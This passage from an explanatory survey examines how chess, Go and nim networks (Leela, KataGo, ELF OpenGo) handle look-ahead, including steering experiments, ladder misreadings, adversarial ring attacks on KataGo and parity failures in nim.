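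These tests rule out the simplest explanation, that Leela does not look ahead at all in forgotten puzzles. Some of the decline in accuracy on longer mates may therefore come from late layers overriding a line that the network had represented. The tests do not show that Leela had worked out that the line wins. The value output gives an average 21.6% chance of winning in forgotten puzzles and 63.0% in solved ones. After the solution's first move is played, the average for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%.

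Sandmann and colleagues attribute the low predicted chance of winning to the moves that the policy would play. Averaging the value output after every legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, gives a 23.0% chance of winning, which is close to the direct prediction. But the value head was trained on games in which tree search chose the moves, and search finds nearly all of these solutions, so a network that had calculated that the position was winning should predict a win. The preference for safety may distort both outputs, since they share the late layers, or the network may represent the right line without calculating how good it is.

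### Measuring the preference for safety

Since Leela tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, the researchers suspected that its late layers favor safe play. They measured this with evaluation terms from Stockfish 8, such as king safety and threats. For each legal move m, they calculated how much the move changes a term c:

Δc(m) = c(position after m) − c(position before m).

They then averaged these changes using the move probabilities π_ℓ(m) from layer ℓ:

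Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) · Δc(m).

Suppose a capture lowers the player's own king safety by 20 hundredths of a pawn and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the capture 70% and the quiet move 30% scores 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10 = −11. If a later layer gives the capture 20% and the quiet move 80%, it scores +4. The method measures which moves a layer favors rather than what its activations represent, so it needs no probe.

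In 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favored moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Layers from about 11 onward increasingly favored moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This pattern would also fit the mate in one that BT4 undervalues. Lin and colleagues attributed that error to the network exaggerating the need for defense around a pawn.

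The shift toward caution may reflect better play rather than a bias. The late layers play far better than the earlier ones, and a weak player who learns to stop giving pointless checks also looks more cautious. To test whether caution explains the forgotten puzzles, the researchers had to alter Leela's caution and see whether its moves changed.

### Steering Leela towards aggression

For each Stockfish term and each layer, Sandmann and colleagues calculated which change to the activations would most increase the full network's preference for that term. They averaged this over all 64 squares and 10,000 positions, which gave one list of 768 numbers, v, scaled to length 1. They then ran the network with altered activations on every square:

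h_new = h + s · L · v

Here L is the average length of the activations at that layer, and s is the strength of the intervention. A negative s steers against the preference. The researchers tried strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, chose the best one on half of the 10,000 general puzzles, and tested it on the other half.

The most effective intervention, at layer 13, reduced Leela's preference for limiting the opponent's threats and raised the share of general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. At s = −0.5, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the large forgotten set, excluding the few puzzles used to choose it. Interventions along random directions helped much less.

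The list v is the same for every square and every position, so it cannot contain the solution to any particular puzzle. Steering must therefore use information already in the activations. This is the best evidence that Leela often has what it needs to choose the winning move.

The steering result is weaker evidence that safety preferences override a finished solution. On the general puzzles, steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones and also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Given the total of 519 newly solved puzzles, these percentages imply that about 280 were forgotten ones and about 240 were puzzles for which no layer had found the full correct sequence of moves. An override of an earlier layer's solution cannot explain those 240. Puzzles usually reward forceful play, so making Leela more aggressive should help with both kinds.

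Steering might also just give Leela a crude preference for captures and checks. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Among 31 Stockfish terms, those that better distinguished such moves from others also tended to steer better, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.37 on two measures. But three of the four safety terms steered better than this relationship predicted, so part of the effect seems to come from something other than the type of move, though the terms are still hand-made substitutes for whatever Leela represents.

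Steering Leela toward exposing the opponent's king worked almost as well at an early layer. With the change made at layer 2, Leela solved 92.1% of the general puzzles. In the forgotten puzzles that it now solved, the correct move's probability changed little through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of its gain in log odds came in the last layer. This supports the claim that aggression works by weakening a late preference for other moves, rather than by helping Leela find the solution earlier.

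All the steering and ablation experiments used one network, and they do not identify which parts of the last layer carry the preference for safety. The steering experiments used only puzzles, and in ordinary positions the same change might make Leela sacrifice pieces for nothing. The 129 new failures suggest that caution is often useful.

### Would training have asked for the winning move?

Leela's policy was trained to match search results, not to solve puzzles. If search usually preferred the quiet moves, favoring them in the last layer would be correct for the training task. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search from Leela's self-play training, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle.

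The search typically stopped after about 860 visits. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the policy loss would have pushed Leela strongly towards the solution.

The settings help search overcome the policy's mistake by treating every unvisited move from the puzzle position as a certain win, so the search tries each one at least once. In the mate in two, a single visit to the queen capture returns a value close to +1, while the retreat to c8 returns about −0.99, so the capture's low prior hardly matters after that.

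This check used the finished network, whereas Leela's real training targets came from games that an earlier model had played. That model might have missed more of the solutions, but the margin is so large that a different target is unlikely to explain most forgotten puzzles.

In forgotten puzzles, the cross-entropy between the prediction and the recomputed target rises from 1.72 at layer 13 to 2.22 in the final output, so the last layer makes the prediction worse. In solved puzzles, the last layer improves the prediction, and the cross-entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.52. The sorting of the puzzles exaggerates this contrast, because a puzzle counts as forgotten only if the final output is wrong.

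Sandmann and colleagues think Leela learned a preference that usually helps and also applies it in the rare positions where it doesn't help. Training adjusts the same parameters for all positions, so a small improvement in millions of ordinary positions can outweigh a bad mistake in a few unusual ones. For example, most sacrifices lose material for nothing, so a general reluctance to make them would lower the training loss.

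### What external search recovers

The full engine corrects most of these mistakes, but it has to search more. The researchers ran Leela's normal engine on the forgotten puzzles with different limits on the number of positions searched. They then repeated the test with the policy head applied to layer 13 instead of the last layer, while the value head still used the whole network.

| Positions searched | Correct move, normal policy | Correct move, policy from layer 13 |
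|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

With the normal policy, the engine needs to search 32 positions to do slightly better than it does with the layer-13 policy and 8 positions. In normal play, the engine does not score unvisited moves as wins, so a low prior can delay the first visit to a sacrifice. Once the search reaches the position after the sacrifice, the value output usually indicates a win.

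Skipping the last layer makes Leela miss some puzzles it would otherwise solve, but a short search recovers most of them. Of the puzzles the full network solves, the layer-13 policy finds the correct move in only 76.7% without search, but in 98.6% with a search of 8 positions and 99.6% with a search of 32.

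## Why do Go networks misread ladders?

In chess, a search of a few dozen positions recovers most of the winning moves that Leela's last layer overrides. In Go, by contrast, strong programs have misjudged ladders even after thousands of simulations. A ladder is a simple tactic, but it can run for more than 50 moves. Following those moves to the end gives the right answer, so a network that could look far ahead should judge ladders correctly.

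### Playing out a ladder

The players take turns placing stones on the points where the lines of a 19-by-19 grid cross. Stones of the same color on neighboring points form a group, and only the points directly above, below, left and right count as neighbors. The empty points neighboring a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, and a group with only one liberty is in atari.

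Suppose Black has a stone on F4 and White has stones on E4, E5 and F3. (Letters name the columns, leaving out I, and numbers count the rows from the bottom.) The black stone has two liberties, F5 and G4. White starts a ladder by playing on one of them.

| Move | Player | Point | Black's liberties afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | G4 | F5 |
| 2 | Black | F5 | F6, G5 |
| 3 | White | F6 | G5 |
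| 4 | Black | G5 | G6, H5 |
| 5 | White | H5 | G6 |
| 6 | Black | G6 | G7, H6 |
| 7 | White | G7 | H6 |

Every black move adds a liberty, and every white move removes one, putting the group back in atari. White has to give atari from the correct side. If White played G6 on move 5, Black would extend to H5 and have three liberties, enough to escape.

Move 7 is move 3 shifted one column to the right and one row up, so the pattern repeats every four moves. On an otherwise empty board, the chase continues diagonally until Black runs out of room near the top right corner, and White captures 27 stones on move 53. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, the forum user xela says a ladder that crosses the whole board takes about 60 moves.

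If a black stone is already on Q15 when the ladder starts, the first 39 moves are the same, but on move 40 Black plays Q14 and connects to that stone. The group now has three liberties, and White can fill only one of them. Players call the stone on Q15 a ladder breaker.

A failed ladder is very bad for White because it leaves White's stones full of weaknesses. For example, Black can now play F7, which puts the white stones on F6 and G7 in atari at the same time, and White can save only one. So whether White's first move on G4 is excellent or terrible depends on a stone 11 rows away.

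*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) says the ladder is often the first tactic a beginner learns. Ladders are easy for people because each player has only one sensible move at a time and the shape keeps repeating. A beginner can trace the zigzag across the board by eye and see what it runs into. Facebook AI (2019), which developed the Go program ELF OpenGo, says human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead.

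Some players use a shortcut instead of reading ladders out. In MikeKyle's forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, John Fairbairn wrote that people do not read out most ladders but apply the "rule of six", checking a diagonal band six points wide for stones that could interfere. Another strong amateur replied that he did not know the rule. People can evidently judge ladders by following the moves or by checking the diagonal, and a network might do either.

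### Distance and depth

Information moves one point per convolution, straight or diagonally. The ladder breaker at Q15 is nine columns and 11 rows from G4, so it cannot affect the activations on G4 before the 11th convolution. Networks with 20 blocks (40 convolutions) and 40 blocks (80 convolutions) can both carry the information that far.

Working out the ladder one move per convolution would take 53 convolutions, too many for the 20-block network but not for the larger one. Treating every four moves as one diagonal step would cover the whole ladder in about 13 steps. The depth of a 20-block network therefore doesn't prevent it from reading long ladders, but the network has to learn a compact method and still evaluate the rest of the board.

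Such a method is harder to learn than it sounds because each layer has its own parameters. The network has to learn a suitable rule for continuing a ladder separately in each layer that takes part, instead of learning one rule and applying it 13 times. This would fit Facebook AI's guess that ELF OpenGo learned ladders by brute force, one length at a time.

### Why search can stop halfway

MCTS adds at most one new position to its tree in each simulation, so it needs at least 53 simulations to follow the example ladder to the end, even if it tries no other moves. That is a small part of a 1,600-simulation search, but the search returns to a line only while the policy and value outputs make it look worth exploring. If the ladder starts several moves into the search, the position where it starts may get only a few simulations.

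The value output can still be wrong when the ladder is nearly over. In xela's tests of Leela Zero, a 6-block network gave Black a 69% chance of winning just before White captured the chased group, and gave White 100% just after. A search that stopped just before the capture would have wrongly favored Black, even after following almost the whole ladder.

Go networks misread ladders partly because strong players rarely play them out. The defender abandons the stone if the ladder works, and the attacker doesn't start a ladder that fails. Self-play games therefore contain few half-finished ladders, and the value network gets little training in judging them. The policy can also learn a misleading habit of continuing escapes, because in self-play between strong networks, a player who has started to run usually has a good reason. xela noticed that even when a network gave a low probability to Black's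 first escaping move, it often strongly favored continuing the escape once that move was played.

xela compared seven Leela Zero networks on two opening positions, one with a working ladder and one with a broken ladder. The table gives the policy's probability for the white move that starts the ladder, and whether White still plays it in the broken case after a search of 2,000 simulations.

| Blocks in the network | Ladder works | Ladder is broken | Plays the broken ladder after search |
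|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 29% | No |
| 5, later version | 54% | 57% | No |
| 6 | 53% | 54% | No |
| 10 | 50% | 47% | Yes |
| 15 | 88% | 93% | Yes |
| 20 | 78% | 82% | Yes |
| 40 | 97% | 3% | No |

Only the 40-block network's policy clearly distinguishes the two positions. In the 5-block networks, the convolutions cannot carry information from the breaker to the start of the ladder. The 10-, 15- and 20-block networks have enough convolutions to do this but still favor the broken ladder, so distance alone cannot explain their error.

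Search helps the smallest networks more than the medium-sized ones. The later 5-block network needed a little over 500 simulations to find that another move was better. The 10-block network gave Black's escape a probability of only 6%, so the search used 34 simulations on it. The search followed the ladder for about 20 moves, still gave White a 79% chance of winning, and turned to other replies before the ladder reached the breaker. A better policy usually makes search more efficient, but here it directed simulations away from the one line that would have corrected the mistake.

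Running many more simulations may not help. In the working-ladder position, the first 5-block network did not choose the ladder even after a million simulations, of which 967,909 went to a worse move. In the same thread, Dave Sigaty ran a later Leela Zero network for 1.3 million simulations after Black had placed a ladder breaker. The network's preferred reply for White did not repair the ladder, and only three simulations tried Black's escape. When Sigaty played the escaping move on the board, the network's estimate of White's chance of winning fell within 2,000 simulations.

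These are amateur tests on a handful of positions. The working and broken positions also differ in more than one corner, so the 40-block network could have responded to something other than the breaker. But the tests show how a search can keep missing a forced line that it would evaluate correctly if it followed the line to the end.

### Ladder inputs, from AlphaGo to KataGo

The first AlphaGo network, in 2016, received information about ladders along with the positions of the stones. A participant in MikeKyle's thread recalls that it had two inputs for ladders, one for moves that capture in a ladder and one for moves that escape. An ordinary program computed these inputs. DeepMind removed them from AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to show that a program could reach the top level without hand-made features. AlphaGo Zero reached that level, but Silver and colleagues noted that it learned ladders late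 in training.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, examined this weakness in their reimplementation of AlphaZero. Their 20-block network trained on about 20 million self-play games. An earlier version of the program won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, although its predicted chance of winning sometimes dropped suddenly. The researchers attribute these drops to weaknesses including ladders.

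The researchers collected 100 difficult ladder positions and used them to test the network, combined with search, at different points in its training. The mistake rate fluctuated considerably. It generally fell while the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, stayed constant. It rose after the researchers reduced the learning rate, then fell again. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move generally helped, but the program still made mistakes late in training.

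Tian and colleagues conclude that the network never fully mastered ladders. They suspect that convolutional networks lack a suitable built-in bias for them and memorise particular situations instead. The fluctuations fit that explanation but are weak evidence for it, because the network's overall playing strength also varied widely. The experiment also measured the network and search together, so it does not show how many ladders the network alone misjudged.

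Using probes, Tomlin and colleagues found that ladders were by far the hardest to detect of the four Go patterns they defined by rules. Ladders were easier to detect in ELF OpenGo than in the network trained to imitate moves, which, in the researchers' informal impression, often played them incorrectly.

KataGo went back to including whether ladders work in the network's input. Of the 18 inputs Wu lists for each point on the board, four concern ladders. Three mark the stones that a ladder can capture now, or could have captured one or two turns earlier. The fourth marks the moves that catch the opponent in a ladder. In the example, G4 would have a 1 in this last input if the ladder worked and a 0 if Q15 held a breaker. The search supplies these inputs for every position it evaluates, so they also help the network with ladders that arise several moves later. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman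 Go AIs* says that this separate ladder module solved the problem in KataGo.

Wu tested how much Go-specific inputs help KataGo by removing all of them, along with two minor rules about passing. Training then took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. The removed inputs also covered liberties and permanently safe groups, so the experiment does not show how much the ladder inputs help on their own.

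KataGo also has global pooling layers, which take the average and maximum of certain activations over the whole board and send them to every point. This carries information across the board in one step, but an average or maximum doesn't show where the information came from. A ladder breaker matters only if it is on the ladder's diagonal, so global pooling is a poor substitute for reading the ladder.

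A 2022 estimate put KataGo's policy, without search, at the level of a top-100 European player. KataGo has trained further since, so later networks are probably stronger. But its networks are given ladder information as input, so their strength without search is weak evidence about whether a network can read ladders itself.

### Replacing some convolutions with attention

If convolutions are a poor fit for ladders, a network with attention should do better, because attention can connect two distant points in a single layer. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared two 10-block networks, one entirely convolutional and the other with three transformer blocks and seven convolutional ones. Both learned to play from a million games by strong human players, not from search results.

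The researchers collected 1,655,000 ladder positions from these games, half of which ended in escape. They froze each trained network, added a small output head, and trained the head to return +1 if the defender could escape and −1 if not. On 166,500 test positions, the head was right 59.15% of the time with the convolutional network and 80.01% with the mixed one.

Ju and colleagues counted any output between −0.5 and 0.5 as wrong, so a head whose outputs always fell in that range would score zero. The first figure therefore does not mean that the convolutional network was barely better than guessing. It would help to know how often each head gave confident wrong outputs, because these point to a different weakness in the network than uncertain outputs do.

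The gap of 21 percentage points is still good evidence that attention makes ladder information easier to obtain. However, with 20 convolutions in its blocks, the convolutional network can barely carry information from one corner to the other, so the gap may partly reflect its limited depth, and a much deeper convolutional network might succeed. As with any probe, the result does not show whether either network used the information to choose moves.

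In one ladder position, an attention head in the mixed network gave large weights to three chased stones and to the distant stone they could reach by escaping, as expected if the network linked a ladder to its breaker. But this is only one example, and the researchers did not remove the connection to see whether the network's move changed.

### One early channel in Leela Zero

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) examines how Leela Zero's largest network judges ladders. The deep convolutional network has 40 blocks and 47 million parameters. Its inputs contain only the stones from the last eight turns and the color of the player to move, with no ladder features. Naomi Bashkansky and Oliver Hayman contributed to the ladder experiments.

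Du built 50 pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair had the same ladder, with Black attacking and about to move, but only one had a breaker. The positions of the ladder and breaker varied between pairs. The average log probability of continuing the ladder was −0.925 without a breaker and −3.375 with one, equivalent to probabilities of 39.7% and 3.4%. The raw network therefore distinguishes these simple cases well.

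To find out where it does so, Du used activation patching, copying activations from the board with a breaker into a run on the board without one. The effect of a replacement is

effect = (ln p_patched − ln p_clear) / (ln p_breaker − ln p_clear),

where p is the probability of the ladder move and "clear" means that there is no breaker. The effect is 0% if the replacement changes nothing and 100% if it lowers the move's probability as much as the real breaker does.

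Ordinary activation patching changes everything that later layers compute from the replaced activations. Du also used path patching, which changes the information along one route only. For example, layer 2 can receive layer 0's output directly or after layer 1 has processed it, and path patching can change the direct route while leaving the other alone. This works most cleanly when each block simply adds its output to what it received. Leela Zero's blocks also set negative numbers to zero after adding, so Du redefined each block's contribution as the difference between the activations after and before the block:

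f̃(x) = ReLU(x + f(x)) − x

Here x is the block's input, f(x) is the output of its convolutions, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With this definition, the final activations are again a sum of contributions, so the researcher can follow each route separately.

Each layer of this network, which Du defines as one block, has 256 channels, and each channel is a 19-by-19 grid with one number for each point. Replacing any one of 104 of these channels throughout the network had an effect below 1%, so a large part of the network is hardly involved. The computation is spread widely across the rest. Layers before the 10th have almost no direct effect on the ladder move, and the direct effect tends to increase in later layers. However, a few late layers make the network less confident in a working ladder.

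But the later layers depend heavily on the output of the first five. Replacing a single channel, number 118, in layers 0 to 4 had an effect of 79.9%, which in the average case would lower the ladder move's probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. This replacement changes only 1,805 numbers (5 layers × 19 × 19 board points), and there is no breaker on the board. The next most important channel, number 244, had an effect of 15.7%.

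This judgment also appears very early in the network. In Du's example, information from the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the point where the ladder continues, and channel 118 looks very different on the two boards by layer 4, which is almost as early as possible.

Channel 118 does not detect ladders, however. When Du moved one of the attacking stones to remove the ladder, the policy changed completely but channel 118 stayed almost the same. Some other part of the network, which Du did not identify, has to recognise that a ladder is starting and combine this with the channel's information about the breaker.

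How the network computes channel 118 is also largely unexplained. Du found 154 layer-channel pairs, spanning 89 channels, that contribute to it. Together they reproduced an effect of only 31.5%, compared with 79.9% for channel 118 itself.

The main results apply to ladders running in one diagonal direction. The rules of Go treat all four directions alike, but a convolutional network has to learn each one separately. Bashkansky and Hayman found a similar early channel for each of the other three directions, so the network seems to have learned much the same solution four times. This makes it less likely that the result for the first direction was a coincidence.

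### Following the moves or checking the diagonal

Du looked for signs of internal search and found a few channels whose activations seemed to play out the ladder. Replacing them did not affect the network's judgment, so they were probably irrelevant to it. Since the network has already judged the ladder by layer 4, Du concludes that it uses simple heuristics instead of internal search.

The timing rules out a calculation that follows the ladder outward from its start to the breaker and then carries the result back. That would need roughly twice as many layers as the direct route, and information about the breaker arrives sooner than that.

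A network could also work backward from the far end of the diagonal. At each point, it would use the answer for the next point along to compute whether a ladder arriving there would succeed. The result would reach the start of the ladder as early as a simple signal from the breaker could. Like channel 118, it would also be present when there was no ladder. Du's results therefore fit both a method that works out the consequences of a ladder and one that only detects a black stone on the diagonal.

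Less simple ladders would separate the two:

| Position | What happens | Checking for a defender's stone | Working out the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defender's stone on the path | The group escapes | Correct | Correct |
| An attacker's stone on the path, before the defender's | The attacker captures | Wrongly predicts escape | Correct |
| The ladder turns before it reaches the stone | Depends on what lies along the new path | Judges by the old diagonal | Follows the turn |

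A slightly better shortcut would get the second case right. Another participant in MikeKyle's thread suggested that a network could find the nearest stone on each of several neighboring diagonals and compare the stones' colors and distances. That would handle many ordinary ladders without representing any moves. Bent ladders are a better test of whether a network represents the moves, because the stone that decides them may be far from the original diagonal.

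Du's pairs use only the simplest kind of breaker, a single stone on the ladder's path, so they cannot settle the question. But they do hint that the network's method is not general. Du used only two starting lengths because the network was much less accurate on shorter and longer ones. A partly played ladder has fewer moves left, so it should be easier to read move by move. Du attributes the difficulty to how rarely such positions appear in training, which suggests that the network recognises the start of a ladder by familiar shapes.

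After xela's tests of the 40-block network, a forum user called Uberdude proposed moving the ladder breaker to the left one point at a time until it no longer works, and seeing how sharply the policy changes. The policy should switch exactly where the breaker stops working if the network works out the ladder, but would change gradually or at the wrong place if the network has only learned that black stones in the far corner are bad for White's ladder.

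## Why do counting and parity defeat strong networks?

KataGo's ladder inputs removed one well-known weakness, but the program still misjudges large groups whose stones form a ring. It may predict a win with more than 99% confidence until one move before the opponent captures the whole group. A group's safety depends on its liberties and eyes. An eye is an empty space that the group encloses, and the opponent can never capture a group with two separate eyes, because filling one still leaves the other. Neural networks have a similar difficulty with nim, a game in which the right move depends on whether certain numbers are odd or even.

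### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It learned much as AlphaZero did, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers blocked this with a fixed rule, they trained another version, which learned to use rings and needed about 14% as much compute as KataGo's own training.

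In these games, KataGo surrounds a small enemy group with stones that link into a closed loop. The opponent then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. The table gives the results against KataGo without the rule about passing.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
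| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Search helps, though the difference between the last two rows is only five games and could easily be due to chance. As with ladders, the value output stays wrong until the capture is almost complete, so it does little to guide the search toward the moves that lead to the capture.

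The opponent is otherwise a poor Go player. According to *Human games*, a page of games from the project, Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. KataGo's losses to it therefore come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

People can exploit the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from the game records and used it without computer help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Scientific American quotes David Wu, who created KataGo, as calling strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

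The trained opponent won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates probably understate how vulnerable the two programs are, because the opponent had never trained against them and its search modeled their moves on KataGo's.

### Wu's explanation: counting round the ring

In the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum post about these results, Wu suggests that the network counts liberties by passing partial totals from stone to stone. A convolution moves information only one point at a time, so this would be an easy method for it to learn. In a simple version, the number that stone i passes to a neighboring stone j in its group is

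m(i→j) = l(i) + Σ m(k→i),

where l(i) is the number of liberties assigned to stone i, and the sum covers its other neighbors in the group, leaving out j. Each stone's total is its own liberties plus all the numbers that reach it.

In a line of stones, with or without branches, the partial totals stop growing once they have arrived from every end of the group, and each stone then has the correct count. A ring has no ends, so the totals keep growing. Suppose 20 stones form the outline of a six-by-six square and have five liberties in total. After 40 steps, the partial totals have gone round twice in each direction, so every stone has a count of at least 20, whereas each stone in a line of 20 with five liberties would have a count of five.

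To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already included. Wu thinks training gives it little reason to learn this, because large rings that are not otherwise safe probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings around a single eye are very common, and a few layers can recognise their shape.

The best evidence that the ring matters comes from Wu's edits to individual positions. KataGo has an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, and therefore which groups will survive. The large error appeared when a connection closed the ring and disappeared when Wu broke the ring, even if the group inside was still surrounded. Another participant had objected that KataGo can solve simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, because those problems contain no large ring.

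In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu also reports finding the same misjudgments in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo. He had also trained shallow networks in which information about eyes spread only part of the way along a large group. These networks predicted that stones near the eyes would live but did not predict the same for distant stones in the group, which were equally safe. This suggests that the information travels from stone to stone, but it does not suggest that the network adds it up repeatedly.

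Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differ by one stone, only one of which contains a ring. The activations differed clearly in a few channels of layer 26, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These are a good place to look for the cause, but the researchers did not establish what the channels represent. Nobody has yet found the repeated count. Wu calls the explanation "not proven" but is more than 70% confident that it is broadly right.

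Wu recommends looking for double-counted eyes first and double-counted liberties second. Two eyes make a group safe whatever surrounds it, so a network that counted one eye twice should clearly predict that a doomed group will live. Extra liberties have a less predictable effect, because a group with many liberties may still die if all the enemy groups around it are permanently safe.

Liberties are also harder to define in a way that matches good play, because strong players care about how many moves a capture would take. If the opponent has to make a preparatory move before filling one of a group's two liberties, the capture takes three moves. A network may well learn an approximation of this number instead of the literal count. KataGo's input also includes some information about liberties, which makes a simple miscount less likely.

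The error concerns the safety of a group already on the board, so it is only indirect evidence about look-ahead. A network might follow the right line and still choose a bad move because it misjudges the ring at the end. But a network that could internally play out the capture would detect that the ring dies, even if it miscounted at the start. The raw network evidently does not do this reliably here.

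### Retraining KataGo on rings

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using ring positions as the starting point for 0.08% of its self-play games, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, a retrained network searching 32 visits won all 50 test games against the original opponent. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the retrained networks. The opponent won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits, still by using rings.

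In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defenses. KataGo's network from May 2024 had more than twice as much training on rings as the one from a year earlier, but a new opponent that used larger, more elongated rings beat it in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

The researchers also alternated between training KataGo's network and training its opponent for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the network's games were against the latest opponent and the rest were self-play. The network soon won more than 95% of games against each opponent when it searched 256 visits per move, but it rarely reached 100%, although these opponents played weak Go. After the ninth round, the researchers trained two more opponents:

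- One continued from the earlier opponents and won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. Its training used 26% as much compute as the network's.
- The other started from an early version of the original opponent and used less than 5% as much compute. It won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

Retraining therefore made the network harder to beat, especially when it searched more, but did not remove the weakness. The opponents varied the ring's size and position, as well as the stones inside it. These variations hardly change the problem for a human player. A network that had learned to judge rings in general should have handled them too, so the results suggest that this one learned to judge mainly the kinds it had trained on.

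### A transformer with the same weakness

Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolutions cause the problem by training a 16-layer transformer through self-play, and it was vulnerable too. They estimate that it plays at the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But an opponent trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits by capturing rings. Even the original opponent, trained only against KataGo's convolutional network, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits.

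The result from Tseng and colleagues counts against any explanation that depends entirely on convolutions. Their conclusion that convolutional networks are not the cause goes further than the experiment, because convolutional networks and transformers could make the same mistake for different reasons. Wu had said beforehand that he did not know whether a transformer would do better. The part of his explanation about scarce training examples could apply to both, since self-play produces few large rings for either to learn from. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, in which a program's only opponent shares its blind spots.

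Errors in counting liberties also occur in a very different kind of Go program. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested a language model on 1,000 pairs of positions in which the same move gave atari in one position but not in the other. The model classified the move correctly in both positions in only 14.6% of pairs, and labeled it atari in both in 58.1%. Its answers seem to have depended more on the move's surroundings than on the exact number of liberties.

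### Nim and the parity of the whole board

Nim is an impartial game, which means that both players have the same moves available in any position. It starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player removes one or more counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Zhou and Riis chose Nim for *Impartial Games* (2022) because a simple calculation finds every winning move, so they could check exactly what a network had learned.

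The calculation writes each heap in binary and counts the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, the player can win by making every column even. Here is a position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
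| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three columns are odd. The only winning move is to remove seven counters from the heap of 9, which leaves 2 (0010 in binary) and makes every column even.

A number's parity is whether it is odd or even, and one heap can reverse the parity of a column. Zhou and Riis point out that hiding a small part of a nim position can therefore remove all information about who is winning. In chess or Go, most of the board usually gives a good idea of who is ahead. A network can start from that rough impression and refine it, but in nim there may be no useful one.

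### What AlphaZero-style training learns in nim

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on nim with five, six and seven heaps. Its network was an LSTM, which reads the position one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. The policy chose winning moves much more often than random play would with five heaps, but hardly more often with seven. The seven-heap program still became stronger than its earlier versions before it stopped improving. Zhou and Riis distinguish a "champion", which can win from the normal starting position, from an "expert", which finds the best move in every position.

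The five-heap program gives the winning first move a probability of 97.9%. But in the position in the table above, it gives 97.4% to removing eight counters from the heap of 9, which loses. After more than four million simulations, the search had visited the winning move only about nine times. The value output for the position after the winning move must also have been wrong, since a good evaluation would have made the search visit that move more often. On seven heaps, the search found none of the three winning first moves after the same number of simulations.

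The value network's accuracy was about 90% with five heaps, over 60% with six and close to 50% with seven. Zhou and Riis treat 50% as the level of random guessing, but these figures are hard to interpret, and the policy results are better evidence. Of the 3,840 five-heap positions, 384 are lost for the player to move, so a network that always predicted a win would be right 90% of the time. Unless the test gave winning and losing positions equal weight, the five-heap result may reflect no knowledge of parity.

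Two further experiments tested whether the network or the training method caused the failure. In one, Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with tables that stored a policy and value for each position. The tables reached about 80% accuracy, and their policy was about twice as accurate as the network's. Search and self-play could therefore produce useful training data on this small board, but the network had trouble learning from it.

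In the other experiment, each player could take counters only from their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter every turn, and the network learned it within ten training iterations. This shows that the program can learn a simple game from the same kind of input. It is weaker evidence that parity was the obstacle in ordinary nim, because the new rules make the game much easier.

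### Leela in a chess position that works like nim

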